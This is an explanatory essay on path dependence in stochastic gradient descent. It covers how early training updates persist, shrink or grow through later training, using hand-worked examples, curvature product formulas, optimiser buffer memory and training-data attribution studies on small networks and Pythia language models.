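# Early stochastic gradient descent updates and path dependence: what the first training steps leave in a finished model

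## Stochastic gradient descent and what path dependence means

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training neural networks. A network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights slightly, thousands of times, using a small sample of the data each time. If two training runs use exactly the same examples, why should it matter what happened in the first few hundred steps? The Pythia models, a family of open language models that researchers use to study training, took 143,000 steps each. The first 300 steps are about 0.2% of that, and the remaining 142,700 could undo their effects.

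*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that even an extremely small change during the first phase of training reliably makes two otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this sensitivity fades quickly as training continues. *PolyPythias* (2025), which adds 45 Pythia runs to the existing five, reports highly consistent training dynamics across different random starts, with a few outlier runs. The two findings are compatible because two runs can have very different weights and still behave much alike.

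### One update at a time

The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on some set of examples. For a language model it is high when the model gave little probability to the word that actually came next. The gradient, g, is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight: it gives how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. At every step the training program takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient of the loss on that batch, and moves all the weights a short way downhill:

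θ ← θ − ηg

Here θ stands for all the weights and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. If one weight is 3.0, its slope is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, the weight becomes 2.95. That is one update, and a run's trajectory is the sequence of weight settings it passes through. The method is "stochastic" because each batch is a random sample, so its gradient is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the data.

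The learning rate usually follows a schedule, climbing from near zero during a warm-up and then decaying. *Finite-Size Gradient Transport in Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes the Pythia recipe, in which the warm-up takes 1% of the run, or 1,430 steps, and the decay follows a cosine curve. The first few hundred steps therefore fall within the warm-up, when steps are still short. Many recipes also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, regardless of what the batch contains. With a decay strength λ, the update rule becomes θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − ηg.

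Curvature is how fast the gradient changes as the weights move in a given direction. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes it in all directions. A steep-sided valley in the loss has high curvature across it and may have almost none along its floor. The random seed is the number the program uses to generate its random choices, mainly the starting weights and the order of the data.

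### What counts as path dependence

When the architecture, data and loss are fixed, training runs can still differ in their starting weights, the order of the examples and the schedule, which together make up a run's route. Training is path dependent with respect to a measurement M of the finished model, such as its test accuracy, if different routes lead to different values of M, and path independent if all routes lead to the same value, up to measurement error. The claim has little content unless M is specified, because two runs will practically always differ in the ninth decimal place of some weight, while any two competent language models will place Paris in France.

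The order of batches matters because the first update moves the weights, so the second batch's gradient is computed at a different point. Suppose a single weight θ starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5. Batch A has loss ½(θ − 1)², which pulls the weight towards 1, and batch B has loss ½(θ + 1)², which pulls it towards −1. The sign of the final weight then depends on which batch comes first. Training on A and then B takes the weight to 0.5 and then to −0.25, while training on B and then A takes it to −0.5 and then to 0.25.

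In real networks, changing either the starting weights or the order of the data produces about as much variation as changing both. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compares sets of five language models, each with 300 million weights. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources added up like independent errors, the last figure would be about 0.0105. Five runs per set are too few to estimate these values precisely, but the pattern fits earlier findings that a small disturbance of any kind is enough to produce most of the spread, so a second adds little. The variation also persists at larger scale. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), the benchmark accuracy of models with 1.3 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens (word fragments), still varied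 substantially when only the starting weights changed.

The learning rate schedule can affect what a network learns, even when it seems to affect only the speed of training. Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, added a small, easily memorised patch to training photographs. A network trained with a low learning rate from the start memorised the patch at once and did worse on photographs without it. A network with a high initial rate did not learn the patch until the rate was lowered.

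### Where a trace can show

A trace is a measurable difference in the finished model caused by a particular earlier update or period of training. Researchers can look for traces in the network's weights or in its function, meaning the outputs it gives for each possible input. A difference in weights may not affect behaviour. For example, swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, changes many weights, but the network still computes exactly the same function. Researchers dispute whether path dependence in the function is high or low.

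Starting weights and data order can affect a model in ways that its final loss doesn't show. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small language models on statements about the positions of cities, such as the distance between two of them. The runs differed only in starting weights and data order, and their final losses all fell within a 5% band. They then trained each model on a new task, finding the angle between two lines that connect cities, using only examples in which all four cities came from the same part of the world. On questions that mixed the Americas with the rest of the world, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Final loss was a poor predictor of this accuracy, and two of the 27 runs with the lowest loss were among the 15 best generalisers.

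To test whether the lucky runs had lucky starting weights or a lucky data order, Yang and Park crossed the starting weights of ten runs with their data orders. A run's score predicted neither how its starting weights would do with another data order nor how its data order would do from other starting weights. The experiment shows that equal loss is weak evidence that two models have the same training history. The task is synthetic and the models are tiny, so the size of the spread may not carry over to large language models.

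Subliminal learning reveals another hidden trace. A "teacher" model with a bias towards some animal writes out sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers picks up the bias. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this with pairs of Pythia models. When teacher and student had the same starting weights but saw the data in different orders, 47% of students ended with a stronger bias than any control student. When they shared the data order but not the starting weights, the figure was 16%. Some effect of the random starting weights apparently survives all of pre-training and helps two models influence each other, though I would not assume that starting weights matter more than data order in other settings.

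But the ranking may be specific to Pythia. Among OLMo models, another open family, 37% of students beat every control when the pair shared starting weights but not a training corpus, and 48% did when the pair shared a corpus but not starting weights.

One can also look at statistics over many training texts, such as the likelihood that the finished model gives them. Each likelihood is still an output of the function, but an average over thousands of texts can reveal a pattern too faint to see in any one of them. For instance, texts from late in the run might get slightly higher likelihoods than texts from early on. This would mean that later updates have more influence on what the model retains of its data, but early updates may still have determined which solution the run reached.

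### The case with no path dependence

For some losses the route leaves nothing behind. A loss f is strongly convex if there is a positive number γ such that, for any two weight settings u and v,

f(u) ≥ f(v) + ⟨∇f(v), u − v⟩ + (γ/2)‖u − v‖²

The first two terms on the right describe the plane that touches the loss at v. The condition keeps the loss above that plane by at least a margin that grows with the square of the distance from v, so the curvature is at least γ in every direction. The loss is therefore shaped like a bowl, with a single minimum. Every run that converges reaches the same weights, so, as Li and colleagues point out, what happens during training has no effect on the final result.

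*Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) bounds how fast two runs come together. The bound holds when both runs apply the same batch, the loss on that batch is strongly convex with curvature between γ > 0 and h, and the learning rate η is at most 2/(h + γ). One update then multiplies the distance between the runs by at most 1 − ηhγ/(h + γ). With h = 1, γ = 0.1 and η = 1, that factor is about 0.91, so after 100 such updates less than a ten-thousandth of the original distance remains.

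The condition that training converges is important here. Suppose the learning rate in the example with batches A and B stays at 0.5 and the batches alternate forever. From any starting point, repeated passes of A then B end ever closer to −⅓, and repeated passes of B then A end ever closer to +⅓. The result eventually depends on which batch came last, but not on the starting point. Both runs settle at the true minimum, 0, only if the learning rate decays. *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Dieuleveut, Durmus and Bach, 2017) analyses the general case, with random batches. On a strongly convex loss with a constant learning rate, the influence of the starting point vanishes exponentially fast, but the weights keep oscillating by an amount proportional to the square root of the learning rate.

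Neural networks fall outside this case because their loss is not convex. *Algorithmic stability and hypothesis complexity* (2017) notes that adding a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which under plain SGD amounts to weight decay, makes any convex loss strongly convex, but this does not apply to a neural network's loss. Swapping two of a network's hidden units gives a different point in weight space with the same loss and the same penalty, so weight decay can't leave just one minimum. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) states that data order is irrelevant to the final solution under convexity but can affect which valley of the loss a neural network ends in.

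### Memory in the optimiser and memory in the weights

Engineers rarely use the bare update rule. With momentum, the program keeps a running average of past gradients, m ← βm + (1 − β)g, and uses m in place of g in the update. Adam and its variant AdamW, both common in language-model training, also keep a running average of squared gradients, v, which sets a separate step size for each weight. These stored averages are called the optimiser's buffers. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) explains that two models with identical weights can take different next steps if their buffers differ, which then makes their weights differ.

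*Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation* (2026) tests this directly on pairs of models that descend from one ancestor by different training routes. The experimenters swapped the squared-gradient averages between the two models in each pair without changing the weights. The gap in how strongly the models responded to further training went from +0.197 to −0.127, so the route that had produced the more responsive models now produced the less responsive ones. Swapping the plain gradient averages changed almost nothing.

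Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, survey effects of this kind. Their formal definition is that training has memory if the next update Δθ depends on the history H even when one already knows the current weights θ and the current batch b:

P(Δθ | θ, b, H) ≠ P(Δθ | θ, b)

They add that this memory depends partly on what counts as the state of the run. If the state includes the weights, the buffers, the position in the data order and any other stored quantities, training is memoryless in the sense that the next update doesn't depend on anything earlier.

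But a memoryless process can be path dependent. The motion of a ball rolling over hilly ground depends only on its present position and speed, yet the valley it ends in still depends on where it started. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis list the route through weight space as a source of training memory, alongside the optimiser and the data order, but their formula doesn't capture it because the route acts through θ, which the formula takes as given. Plain SGD with independent random batches has no memory under this formula, but two such runs can still end at different weights.

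A gradient's weight in a buffer's running average is multiplied by β at each step, so it halves after log(0.5)/log(β) steps. The half-lives below are rounded from those Sevetlidis and Pavlidis list, and the last column follows from the same formula.

| β | Half-life (steps) | Steps until a thousandth remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 66 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 135 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 687 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 6,904 |

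Pythia used 0.9 for the gradient average and 0.95 for the squared gradients. By the end of its 1,430-step warm-up, even the slower buffer had gone through more than 100 half-lives. With β = 0.999, the first gradient of a 143,000-step run would enter the final buffer with a relative weight of about 10⁻⁶². Other stored quantities mostly cover recent training too, such as the running means that some image networks use to normalise their inputs. A trace that lasts a whole run must therefore be in the weights. (Under AdamW the weights also act as a kind of average over recent updates, though typically over a much longer span than the buffers.)

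To find out which component carries an effect, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis propose copying the complete state of a run, changing one component in one copy, training both copies on the same batches for one or two half-lives, and then letting both finish training. They propose this because they think the field still has no standard way to measure how much each source matters.

Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, ran a related experiment on pairs of small networks that classify handwritten digits. Both networks in a pair began with identical weights, but one learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned the two groups in the opposite order. Mutlu then cleared the momentum buffers and trained both networks on the same batches of all ten digits, in the same sequence. After 50,000 of these shared updates, the accuracy gap averaged 0.18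 percentage points over five pairs, but the two networks still disagreed on about 2.9% of test images. A score for how differently their inner layers represent the images, which is zero for a perfect match, was 0.15 after 10,000 shared updates and 0.19 after 50,000.

The buffers were empty at the start of the shared phase and the later data were identical, so the weights must have carried the difference. The recipe had no weight decay to shrink old differences, and five pairs of small networks are weak evidence about networks in general. The score also shows only that the two networks never merged, not that someone could examine one of them and tell which digits came first.

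## What later training does to one early update: shrink it, keep it or enlarge it

Any effect of an early update that lasts the whole run is stored in the weights. To see what later training does to it, suppose two runs are identical until step t, when the weights of one receive a small extra change δ, such as a deliberate perturbation or the push from one additional training example. Both runs then use the same batches in the same order. Whether the difference between their weights shrinks, stays the same or grows depends mostly on the curvature of the loss along the training path.

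### The product formula

Let θₛ be the weights of the unchanged run at step s, and δₛ the difference between the two runs. Each run subtracts the learning rate times its own gradient, so the new difference is

δₛ₊₁ = δₛ − ηₛ[gₛ(θₛ + δₛ) − gₛ(θₛ)]

The bracket holds the difference between two gradients of the same batch at two nearby points. For a small δₛ it is approximately Hₛδₛ, where Hₛ is the Hessian of the loss on that batch. This gives

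δₛ₊₁ ≈ (I − ηₛHₛ)δₛ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. If step t + k is the last of the run, applying the rule at every step from t onwards gives

final difference ≈ (I − ηₜ₊ₖHₜ₊ₖ) ⋯ (I − ηₜ₊₁Hₜ₊₁)(I − ηₜHₜ) δ

In the simplest case, δ lies along a direction with constant curvature h, and the learning rate stays at η. Each step then multiplies the difference by 1 − ηh. The table gives the result for a learning rate of 0.01.

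| Curvature h | Factor per step | Factor after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.00004 |
| 0.01 | 0.9999 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.1 | 1.001 | 2.7 |
| −1 | 1.01 | about 21,000 |

With positive curvature the runs sit on the side of a valley. The run that is higher up has the steeper slope beneath it, so it moves down further and the gap closes. With zero curvature both runs have the same gradient and move in parallel. Negative curvature means a ridge, where the slope gets steeper with distance from the top, so two runs near the top move apart. (Positive curvature shrinks a difference only while ηh is below 2. Above that, each step overshoots the valley floor by so much that the difference grows.)

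When the learning rate η times the curvature h is small, k steps multiply the difference by about exp(−ηkh). For a given curvature, the effect therefore depends only on the sum of the learning rates, so a long stretch of training at a tiny learning rate barely changes an old difference. In a real network, the curvature varies from batch to batch and as the weights move, so a difference can shrink for a while and then grow.

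### Two examples to work by hand

Training can preserve a difference between two runs' weights even in a model with two weights and one training point. The input is x = (1, 1), the target is y = 2 and the model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so the squared loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)². The gradient is the same for both weights, so every update moves them by equal amounts. The curvature is 2 along the direction (1, 1) and 0 along (1, −1). With a learning rate of η = 0.1, each step multiplies the difference between the runs by 0.8 along (1, 1) and leaves it unchanged along (1, −1).

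One run starts at (0, 0) and the other at (0.4, 0). The shift of (0.4, 0) is the sum of (0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, −0.2). After 20 steps, only about 1% of the (0.2, 0.2) part is left, since 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012, while the (0.2, −0.2) part hasn't changed. The runs end at (1, 1) and (1.2, 0.8). Both predict exactly 2 for the training point, so they have the same training loss. But for the new input x = (1, 0), the first predicts 1 and the second 1.2.

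The direction (1, −1) is flat only because no training input has a component along it. If the data also contained the input (1, −1) with target 0, each update on that point would multiply the surviving part by 0.8, and both runs would end at (1, 1). Weight decay would also shrink the surviving part.

Later training can enlarge an early difference even in a model with one weight. Let the loss be −w²/2 + w⁴/4, which has a local maximum at w = 0 and two equally deep minima at w = −1 and w = +1. The curvature is −1 + 3w², so with a learning rate of η = 0.1, each step multiplies a small gap between two runs by about 1.1 near the maximum and 0.8 near either minimum. Runs that start at +0.001 and −0.001 each take nearly 70 steps to get halfway to a minimum, but they end at +1 and −1, so the gap between them grows from 0.002 to 2. If a run has already settled near w = 1, a shift of 0.002 shrinks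 to about 1% of its size within 20 steps.

Here the early shift determines which solution the run reaches, while the late shift has almost no lasting effect. In the two-weight example, timing makes no difference to the part of the shift that survives, because the loss is flat in that direction throughout training. The formula does not imply that early updates generally matter more or less than late ones. An early update is multiplied by more of the factors, which shrink it where the curvature is positive and enlarge it where the curvature is negative.

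### The product measured in a small network

Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, computed the whole product for a real but tiny network with one hidden layer of 64 units and 4,810 weights in total. The network learned to classify small images of handwritten digits over 25 passes through the data. They differentiated the final weights with respect to the starting weights, which gives the effect of a small change made at step 0. The singular values of the resulting matrix are the factors by which training stretches or shrinks changes along a set of perpendicular directions.

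All three cases turned up. Along roughly 500 directions training enlarged the change, in some by orders of magnitude. Along about 750 it shrank the change. Along about 3,000, nearly two-thirds of the total, the factor was extremely close to 1, and the change also came out pointing the same way as it went in. (The boundaries are gradual, so the counts don't quite add up to 4,810.)

The kept directions had almost no effect on the network's predictions for ordinary test images, but on images of white noise they had about as much effect as other directions. As in the x = (1, 0) case, a surviving difference shows up on inputs unlike the training data. Flatness here also depended on the training data. When Belrose and Scherlis trained on white noise instead of digits, hardly any kept directions remained. Shuffling the labels changed the set of kept directions much less.

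Belrose and Scherlis also found that the weights barely move along the kept directions during training. That makes sense, because typical data produce little gradient in directions where their loss is flat. The kept directions therefore preserve the random starting weights far more than anything the network learned from an early batch, so the result doesn't mean that two-thirds of every early update survives. An early example could have a lasting effect along these directions mainly if it differed from everything that came later.

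A perturbation in a random direction, by contrast, has about a tenth of its squared length in the 500 enlarged directions, so some part of it nearly always grows. The network is too small to justify applying any of these proportions to a language model, although the paper's appendix reports a partial repeat on a network more than ten times larger.

### Two runs that differ in one training example

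Hardt and colleagues studied the same growth and shrinkage to show that a model trained for a reasonable number of steps does about as well on new data as on its training data. This is true if training is stable, meaning that replacing any one of the n training examples hardly changes the model's losses. So they compared two runs with the same starting point and the same random order of examples, but with one training example replaced in the second run.

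Call the distance between the runs d. It starts at 0 and stays there until the runs reach the example that differs. After that there are two kinds of step:

- If both runs use a shared example, the new distance is at most a·d, where the factor a depends on the shape of the loss.
- If they use the differing example, the distance can also rise by up to 2ηL, where L is the largest possible size of a gradient. Each run moves by at most ηL, and the two could move in opposite directions.

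This is the growth recursion. Each step picks the differing example with probability 1/n, so averaging over the random order bounds the expected distance after T steps. In the table, γ and h are again the lower and upper limits on the curvature. For a non-convex loss, h also limits the size of any negative curvature.

| Loss | Factor a | Bound on the expected distance |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex, constant η ≤ 1/h | 1 − ηγ | 2L/(γn) |
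| Convex, η ≤ 2/h | 1 | (2L/n) × the sum of all learning rates |
| Non-convex, learning rate at most c/t at step t | 1 + ηh | 2L/(h(n − 1)) × (T/t₀)^(hc), if the runs are still identical at step t₀ |

In the strongly convex case, differences shrink steadily, so the bound doesn't depend on the length of the run. In the convex case, shrinkage isn't guaranteed, so the bound adds up every push as though each one survived in full. The two-weight example above shows that this can happen. In the non-convex case, old differences may grow at every shared step, and the bound depends on when growth can begin.

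With hc = 1 and a run of 10,000 steps, the factor T/t₀ is 2 if the runs are still identical at step 5,000, and 100 if they are only known to be identical up to step 100. An early encounter is worse because more growth steps follow it and because the higher learning rate at the start makes the initial push larger.

Hardt and colleagues still get a useful bound because any given example is unlikely to appear early. With 50,000 examples in random order, the chance that a particular one appears in the first 100 steps is at most 0.2%. They assume the worst outcome if the example appears before step t₀, apply the growth bound if it doesn't, and choose t₀ to balance the two. For hc = 1, the bound on the change in loss grows like √T/n.

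This works for the average example, but every run has a first example. The theorem gives almost no information about that example's effect, because it relies on early encounters being rare. So it supports the idea that early examples *can* have an outsized effect on a neural network, but doesn't show that they do.

The factor 1 + ηh can also overstate growth, because it counts strong positive curvature as enlarging a difference as much as negative curvature of the same size. In the two-valley example, the curvature at points between −1 and +1 never exceeds 2 in size, so the bound allows growth by a factor of 1.2 per step. The fastest actual growth is a factor of 1.1, and the difference shrinks near the valleys. Under a constant learning rate, the worst case grows exponentially with the number of steps, but Kwok and colleagues found no such growth in the distance between real runs.

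In this analysis, gradient clipping, which caps the size of each gradient, lowers L and so reduces how far any one example can move the weights. Weight decay of strength μ lowers the non-convex factor from 1 + ηh to 1 + η(h − μ). The original bounds cover plain SGD, and *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) analyzes SGD with momentum.

### Estimating the effect of one example at one step

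The product formula can estimate what happened in a particular run as well as bound the worst case. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, asked how the final weights would differ if one example had been missing from its batch and everything else had stayed the same. In a batch of B examples, removing one with gradient g changes the weights by (η/B)g at that step. Each later step then multiplies this change by its own factor I − ηH. If the example appears in several passes over the data, the estimate is the sum of the resulting terms, one for each appearance.

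Multiplying these matrices out is impractical for a large network, so Hara and colleagues work backwards. They choose a quantity of interest, such as the loss on some test data, and take its gradient u at the final weights. They then multiply u by the factor for the last step, then by the factor for the step before, and so on. At each step, they estimate the effect of removing an example from that step by taking the product of the current u and the example's gradient, scaled by η/B. A single backward pass covers every training example, and each step takes little compute because it needs only the product of the Hessian with one vector. However, the program must have access to the weights at every step.

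The usual alternative is the influence function, a tool from statistics. It uses only the final weights and assumes that training has reached a unique minimum. It therefore gives two copies of the same text the same score even if the model saw one in the first batch and the other in the last, so it can't measure the effect of timing.

Hara and colleagues tested both methods by retraining without each of 200 examples in turn. The table lists the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the estimated effects and the true effects found by retraining, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. The networks had two layers of eight units each.

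| Data | Logistic regression, product formula | Logistic regression, influence function | Network, product formula | Network, influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 20 Newsgroups (posts) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| MNIST (digits 1 and 7) | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

The formula works very well when the loss is convex, as in logistic regression. For neural networks it does better than the influence function but is still far from reliable, even though these networks are very small and were trained for only ten passes over 200 examples.

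In a second experiment, on larger image sets, Hara and colleagues used the scores to find harmful examples. Retracing only the last of 20 passes worked about as well as retracing all of them. This doesn't show that early appearances are unimportant, because in the main version of the experiment they also removed the examples only during the last pass when they retrained. Retracing that pass alone therefore provided all the information needed.

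Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, reduced the computation this approach requires. As far as they knew, no one had applied the exact calculation to a model with more than 300,000 weights. Their method, SOURCE, divides the run into a few segments and treats the average curvature and gradient as constant within each one. The factors for a segment of k steps then combine into a single exponential, so the method needs only six saved checkpoints instead of thousands. They used it on models of up to 120 million weights, where it predicted the results of retraining better than existing methods did. The advantage was clearest for models that had not converged or had gone through several stages of training. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) also cites not needing a converged model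 as an advantage of such "unrolled" methods.

The algebra of SOURCE also makes it clear how repeated encounters add up. Suppose an example keeps turning up during a segment and pushes equally hard each time along a direction with curvature h. Its accumulated effect at the end of the segment is proportional to

(1 − exp(−ηkh))/h

With η = 0.1 and k = 100, this is about 1 when h = 1 and about 10 when h = 0.001. In the steep direction, later training has erased the effect of all but the last few encounters, while in the nearly flat direction every encounter keeps almost all of its effect. Bae and colleagues describe training as "forgetting" the weights' components in high-curvature directions and retaining information in low-curvature ones.

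To keep the calculation stable, SOURCE replaces the true Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, a standard approximation that never has negative curvature for the usual losses. Each factor can then shrink a difference or keep it, but cannot enlarge it by the ridge mechanism. The approximation may be harmless for predicting the average effect of removing data, but it leaves a serious gap because it rules out in advance the case in which an early update determines which valley the run ends in.

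### Which stages of training matter

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, applied the formula to a language model. They also used a version of the Gauss-Newton matrix, built from the gradients of individual training examples. With this matrix, each later example reduces an early example's effect in proportion to the overlap between their gradients. Suppose a text on quantum computing appears early in training. If many similar texts follow, the first text hardly matters, because the model learns much the same thing from the others. In terms of curvature, the later texts make the loss steep along the first text's gradient. If nothing similar follows, the first text's effect persists.

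Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-410M on 1% of the Pile, the large text collection used for the Pythia models, and estimated how much each batch affected the final model's loss on held-out text. They found three phases:

1. A very short opening phase, while the loss falls rapidly, has exceptionally high influence.
2. A much longer stretch in the early and middle part of the run has low influence.
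3. After that, influence climbs gradually, so that later batches matter more than those shortly before them.

Wang and colleagues explain the opening peak by the size of the gradients, which are large at first and then fall quickly. The first updates are therefore large, and the smaller ones that follow don't fully erase them. Batches from the second phase produce smaller updates, and most of training is still to come after them. When Wang and colleagues tracked the scores across checkpoints, the opening batches lost much of their influence but still scored higher than many later ones.

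GPT-2, trained for three passes over Wikipedia articles, provides an example of the low phase. The test text was an exact copy of a training text about a military video game. After the first pass, an article on war history had the highest influence score, because the model had seen the matching text during the low phase and later training had reduced its effect. After the second and third passes, the matching text ranked first.

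Several simplifications limit what can be concluded from the three phases. The scores divide each batch's influence by its learning rate, which makes batches comparable as pieces of data, but the actual effect of an update includes the learning rate. If a schedule starts near zero and decays at the end, the first and last updates have less effect than the curve suggests. The calculation also assumes plain SGD, when the usual optimiser is Adam, and ignores interactions between layers. Because it leaves out negative curvature too, the opening peak reflects large early pushes that survive and can't reflect the growth of small early differences.

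Wang and colleagues checked the estimates against real retraining only on a small network for handwritten digits. The estimates correlated well with the retraining results, but the tests removed examples either from the last pass or from all passes. They did not test removing examples only from the beginning, which is what the most striking claim is about.

However, they also ran an experiment that doesn't rely on the scores. While training Pythia-410M, they picked batches whose gradients aligned well with those of held-out text, and did this during different parts of training. Picking batches only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 gave nearly the same result as picking them throughout. Picking only in the opening phase, less than 4% of training, gave about half of the full improvement. This is good evidence that the text a model trains on at the very start can affect its final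 loss. It doesn't show that the finished model retains those particular texts, since better early batches could instead have made the rest of training more effective.

When updates have the most influence depends on how influence is measured. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, scored each update by how much it reduced the squared distance between the current weights and the final ones. In Pythia-1.4B, the average score peaked at around step 40,000 of 143,000 and was lower at both the beginning and the end. Towards the end, 8–10% of the sampled examples pushed the weights away from their final position, up from at most about 1% for most of the first 70,000 steps. The kind of text that reduced the distance most also changed, from literature early on to science and technology later.

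These results don't contradict those of Wang and colleagues, because a step can influence the final weights without moving the run much closer to them. In the two-valley example, a run that starts at +0.001 moves to 0.0011 in its first step, which reduces its squared distance from +1 by 0.0002. A step from 0.5 reduces it by about 0.036, some 180 times as much. Yet a small shift could have sent the run to the other valley at the start but not at 0.5. The estimates of Nishida and colleagues are also least accurate early in training. For the smallest Pythia model, the correlation between their checkpoint-based scores and the exact ones was 0.62 for steps 1,000 to 2,000 and 0.95 for steps 100,000 to 101,000.

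### Exact derivatives and the limit of the linear approximation

Some of the error in these estimates comes from shortcuts in computing the curvature, and newer methods remove that part. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the exact derivative of a model's output with respect to each training example's weight, through every step of training and including Adam's stored averages. Its underlying algorithm, REPLAY, needs few saved checkpoints. *GUILD* (2026), which uses MAGIC to choose demonstrations for imitation learning, explains that REPLAY recreates any missing step by rerunning the updates from the last checkpoint before it.

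To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the starting weights and the data order, removed a random 1% of the training data, and compared the losses MAGIC predicted with the actual losses after retraining. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the correlation was 0.96, against 0.25 for existing methods. For fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC still approximates the loss as a linear function of the amount of data removed, so these results suggest that the linear approximation was not the main source of error in the older estimates, at least for changes of this size.

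This requires training to be smooth, meaning roughly that doubling a small change in the data doubles the effect on the output. Ilyas and Engstrom state that many standard training routines are not smooth and often have to be altered slightly to become so. A run that is highly sensitive to tiny early changes fails this condition. The high correlations therefore come from runs in which chaotic growth is mild, and they can't show that it is mild in ordinary training. The tests also removed examples at random and did not compare how predictable the effects of early and late appearances were.

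Computation is another limit, since each derivative takes about as much as training the model and covers only one output. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) addresses the case where someone wants to know how every training example influences many outputs at once.

Replacing the difference between two gradients with Hₛδₛ is an approximation, and computing the derivative more accurately doesn't remove its error. The replacement is exact if the curvature is the same everywhere, as in the two-weight example. Otherwise the error depends on how fast the curvature changes as the weights move. For non-convex losses, Hara and colleagues proved only an error bound that grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps, with the learning rate set lower for longer runs. Wang and colleagues derived a bound that doesn't grow with the length of the run, but it relies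 on extra assumptions that simplify real training.

The two-valley example shows how badly the approximation can fail. Along the run that starts at +0.001, the formula's early factors are close to 1.1 and enlarge a difference about 400-fold. Once the run passes w ≈ 0.58, the curvature turns positive and the later factors shrink the difference towards zero. The formula therefore predicts that a run started at −0.001 will also end at +1, but it ends at −1. The prediction is right for a small enough shift; for example, a run started at 0.0011 also ends at +1.

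The exact rule is the same as the approximate one, except that the curvature in each factor is averaged along the straight line between the two runs. For starts at +0.001 and −0.001, that line always crosses the ridge. The exact factor starts at 1.1 and falls to 1 as the runs settle, so the difference grows to 2 and stays there. The approximate formula uses only the curvature at one run's position, at the bottom of a valley, where differences shrink. An attribution method that relies on it would give this early shift a score near zero, even though the shift determined where the run ended.

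## Why recent updates weigh more and when early ones are erased

Each update displaces the weights, so the product formula also determines how much of that displacement remains at the end of training. Where later steps shrink the displacement, recent updates weigh more because fewer steps follow them. How fast the displacement shrinks depends on the curvature, learning rate, weight decay and optimiser.

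### The same two updates in either order

Take two batches, A and B, with gradients g_A and g_B and Hessians H_A and H_B, all measured at the current weights θ. An update on A moves the weights to θ − ηg_A. At that point the gradient of B is no longer g_B but about g_B − ηH_B g_A. The two orders therefore lead to

A then B: θ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_B g_A

B then A: θ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_A g_B

and the difference between them is η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B). Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, proves that the error of this formula is at most a constant times η³, provided that the learning rate is small and the Hessians of both losses change at a bounded rate near θ. Mathematicians call the quantity in brackets the Lie bracket of the two gradient fields. *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning* (2023), by Benoit Dherin, introduced it to deep learning.

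For example, suppose A has the loss ½w² and B has the loss ½(w − 1)², so that A pulls the weight towards 0 and B pulls it towards 1. The weight starts at 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.1. Training on A and then B takes the weight to 0.45 and then to 0.505. Training on B and then A takes it to 0.55 and then to 0.495. The formula gives the same gap of 0.01, since both curvatures are 1 and the gradients are 0.5 and −0.5. Either way, the weight ends slightly nearer to the target of the last batch.

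The last step has more effect here because the curvature is positive. After updating on A and then B, the weights are θ − η(I − ηH_B)g_A − ηg_B. The second update multiplies A's contribution by I − ηH_B, which is 0.9 here, while B's contribution stays at full size.

Where the loss has negative curvature, the earlier of two updates has more effect on the final weight. Let A have the loss −½(w + 1)² and B the loss −½(w − 1)², and start at w = 0, where A pushes the weight up and B pushes it down by the same amount. With a learning rate of 0.1, training on A and then B takes the weight to 0.1 and then to 0.01. The opposite order takes it to −0.1 and then to −0.01. The weight ends on the side to which the first batch pushed it because the second update multiplies that first displacement by 1.1. Recent updates therefore weigh more in regions where training pulls nearby runs together, but not on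 a ridge.

At this level of approximation, the order of the two batches has no effect if neither batch's curvature acts on the other's gradient, for instance because they affect separate weights. According to *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning*, the bracket should be large when the data distribution changes sharply between two phases of training.

### How far the two-step formula reaches

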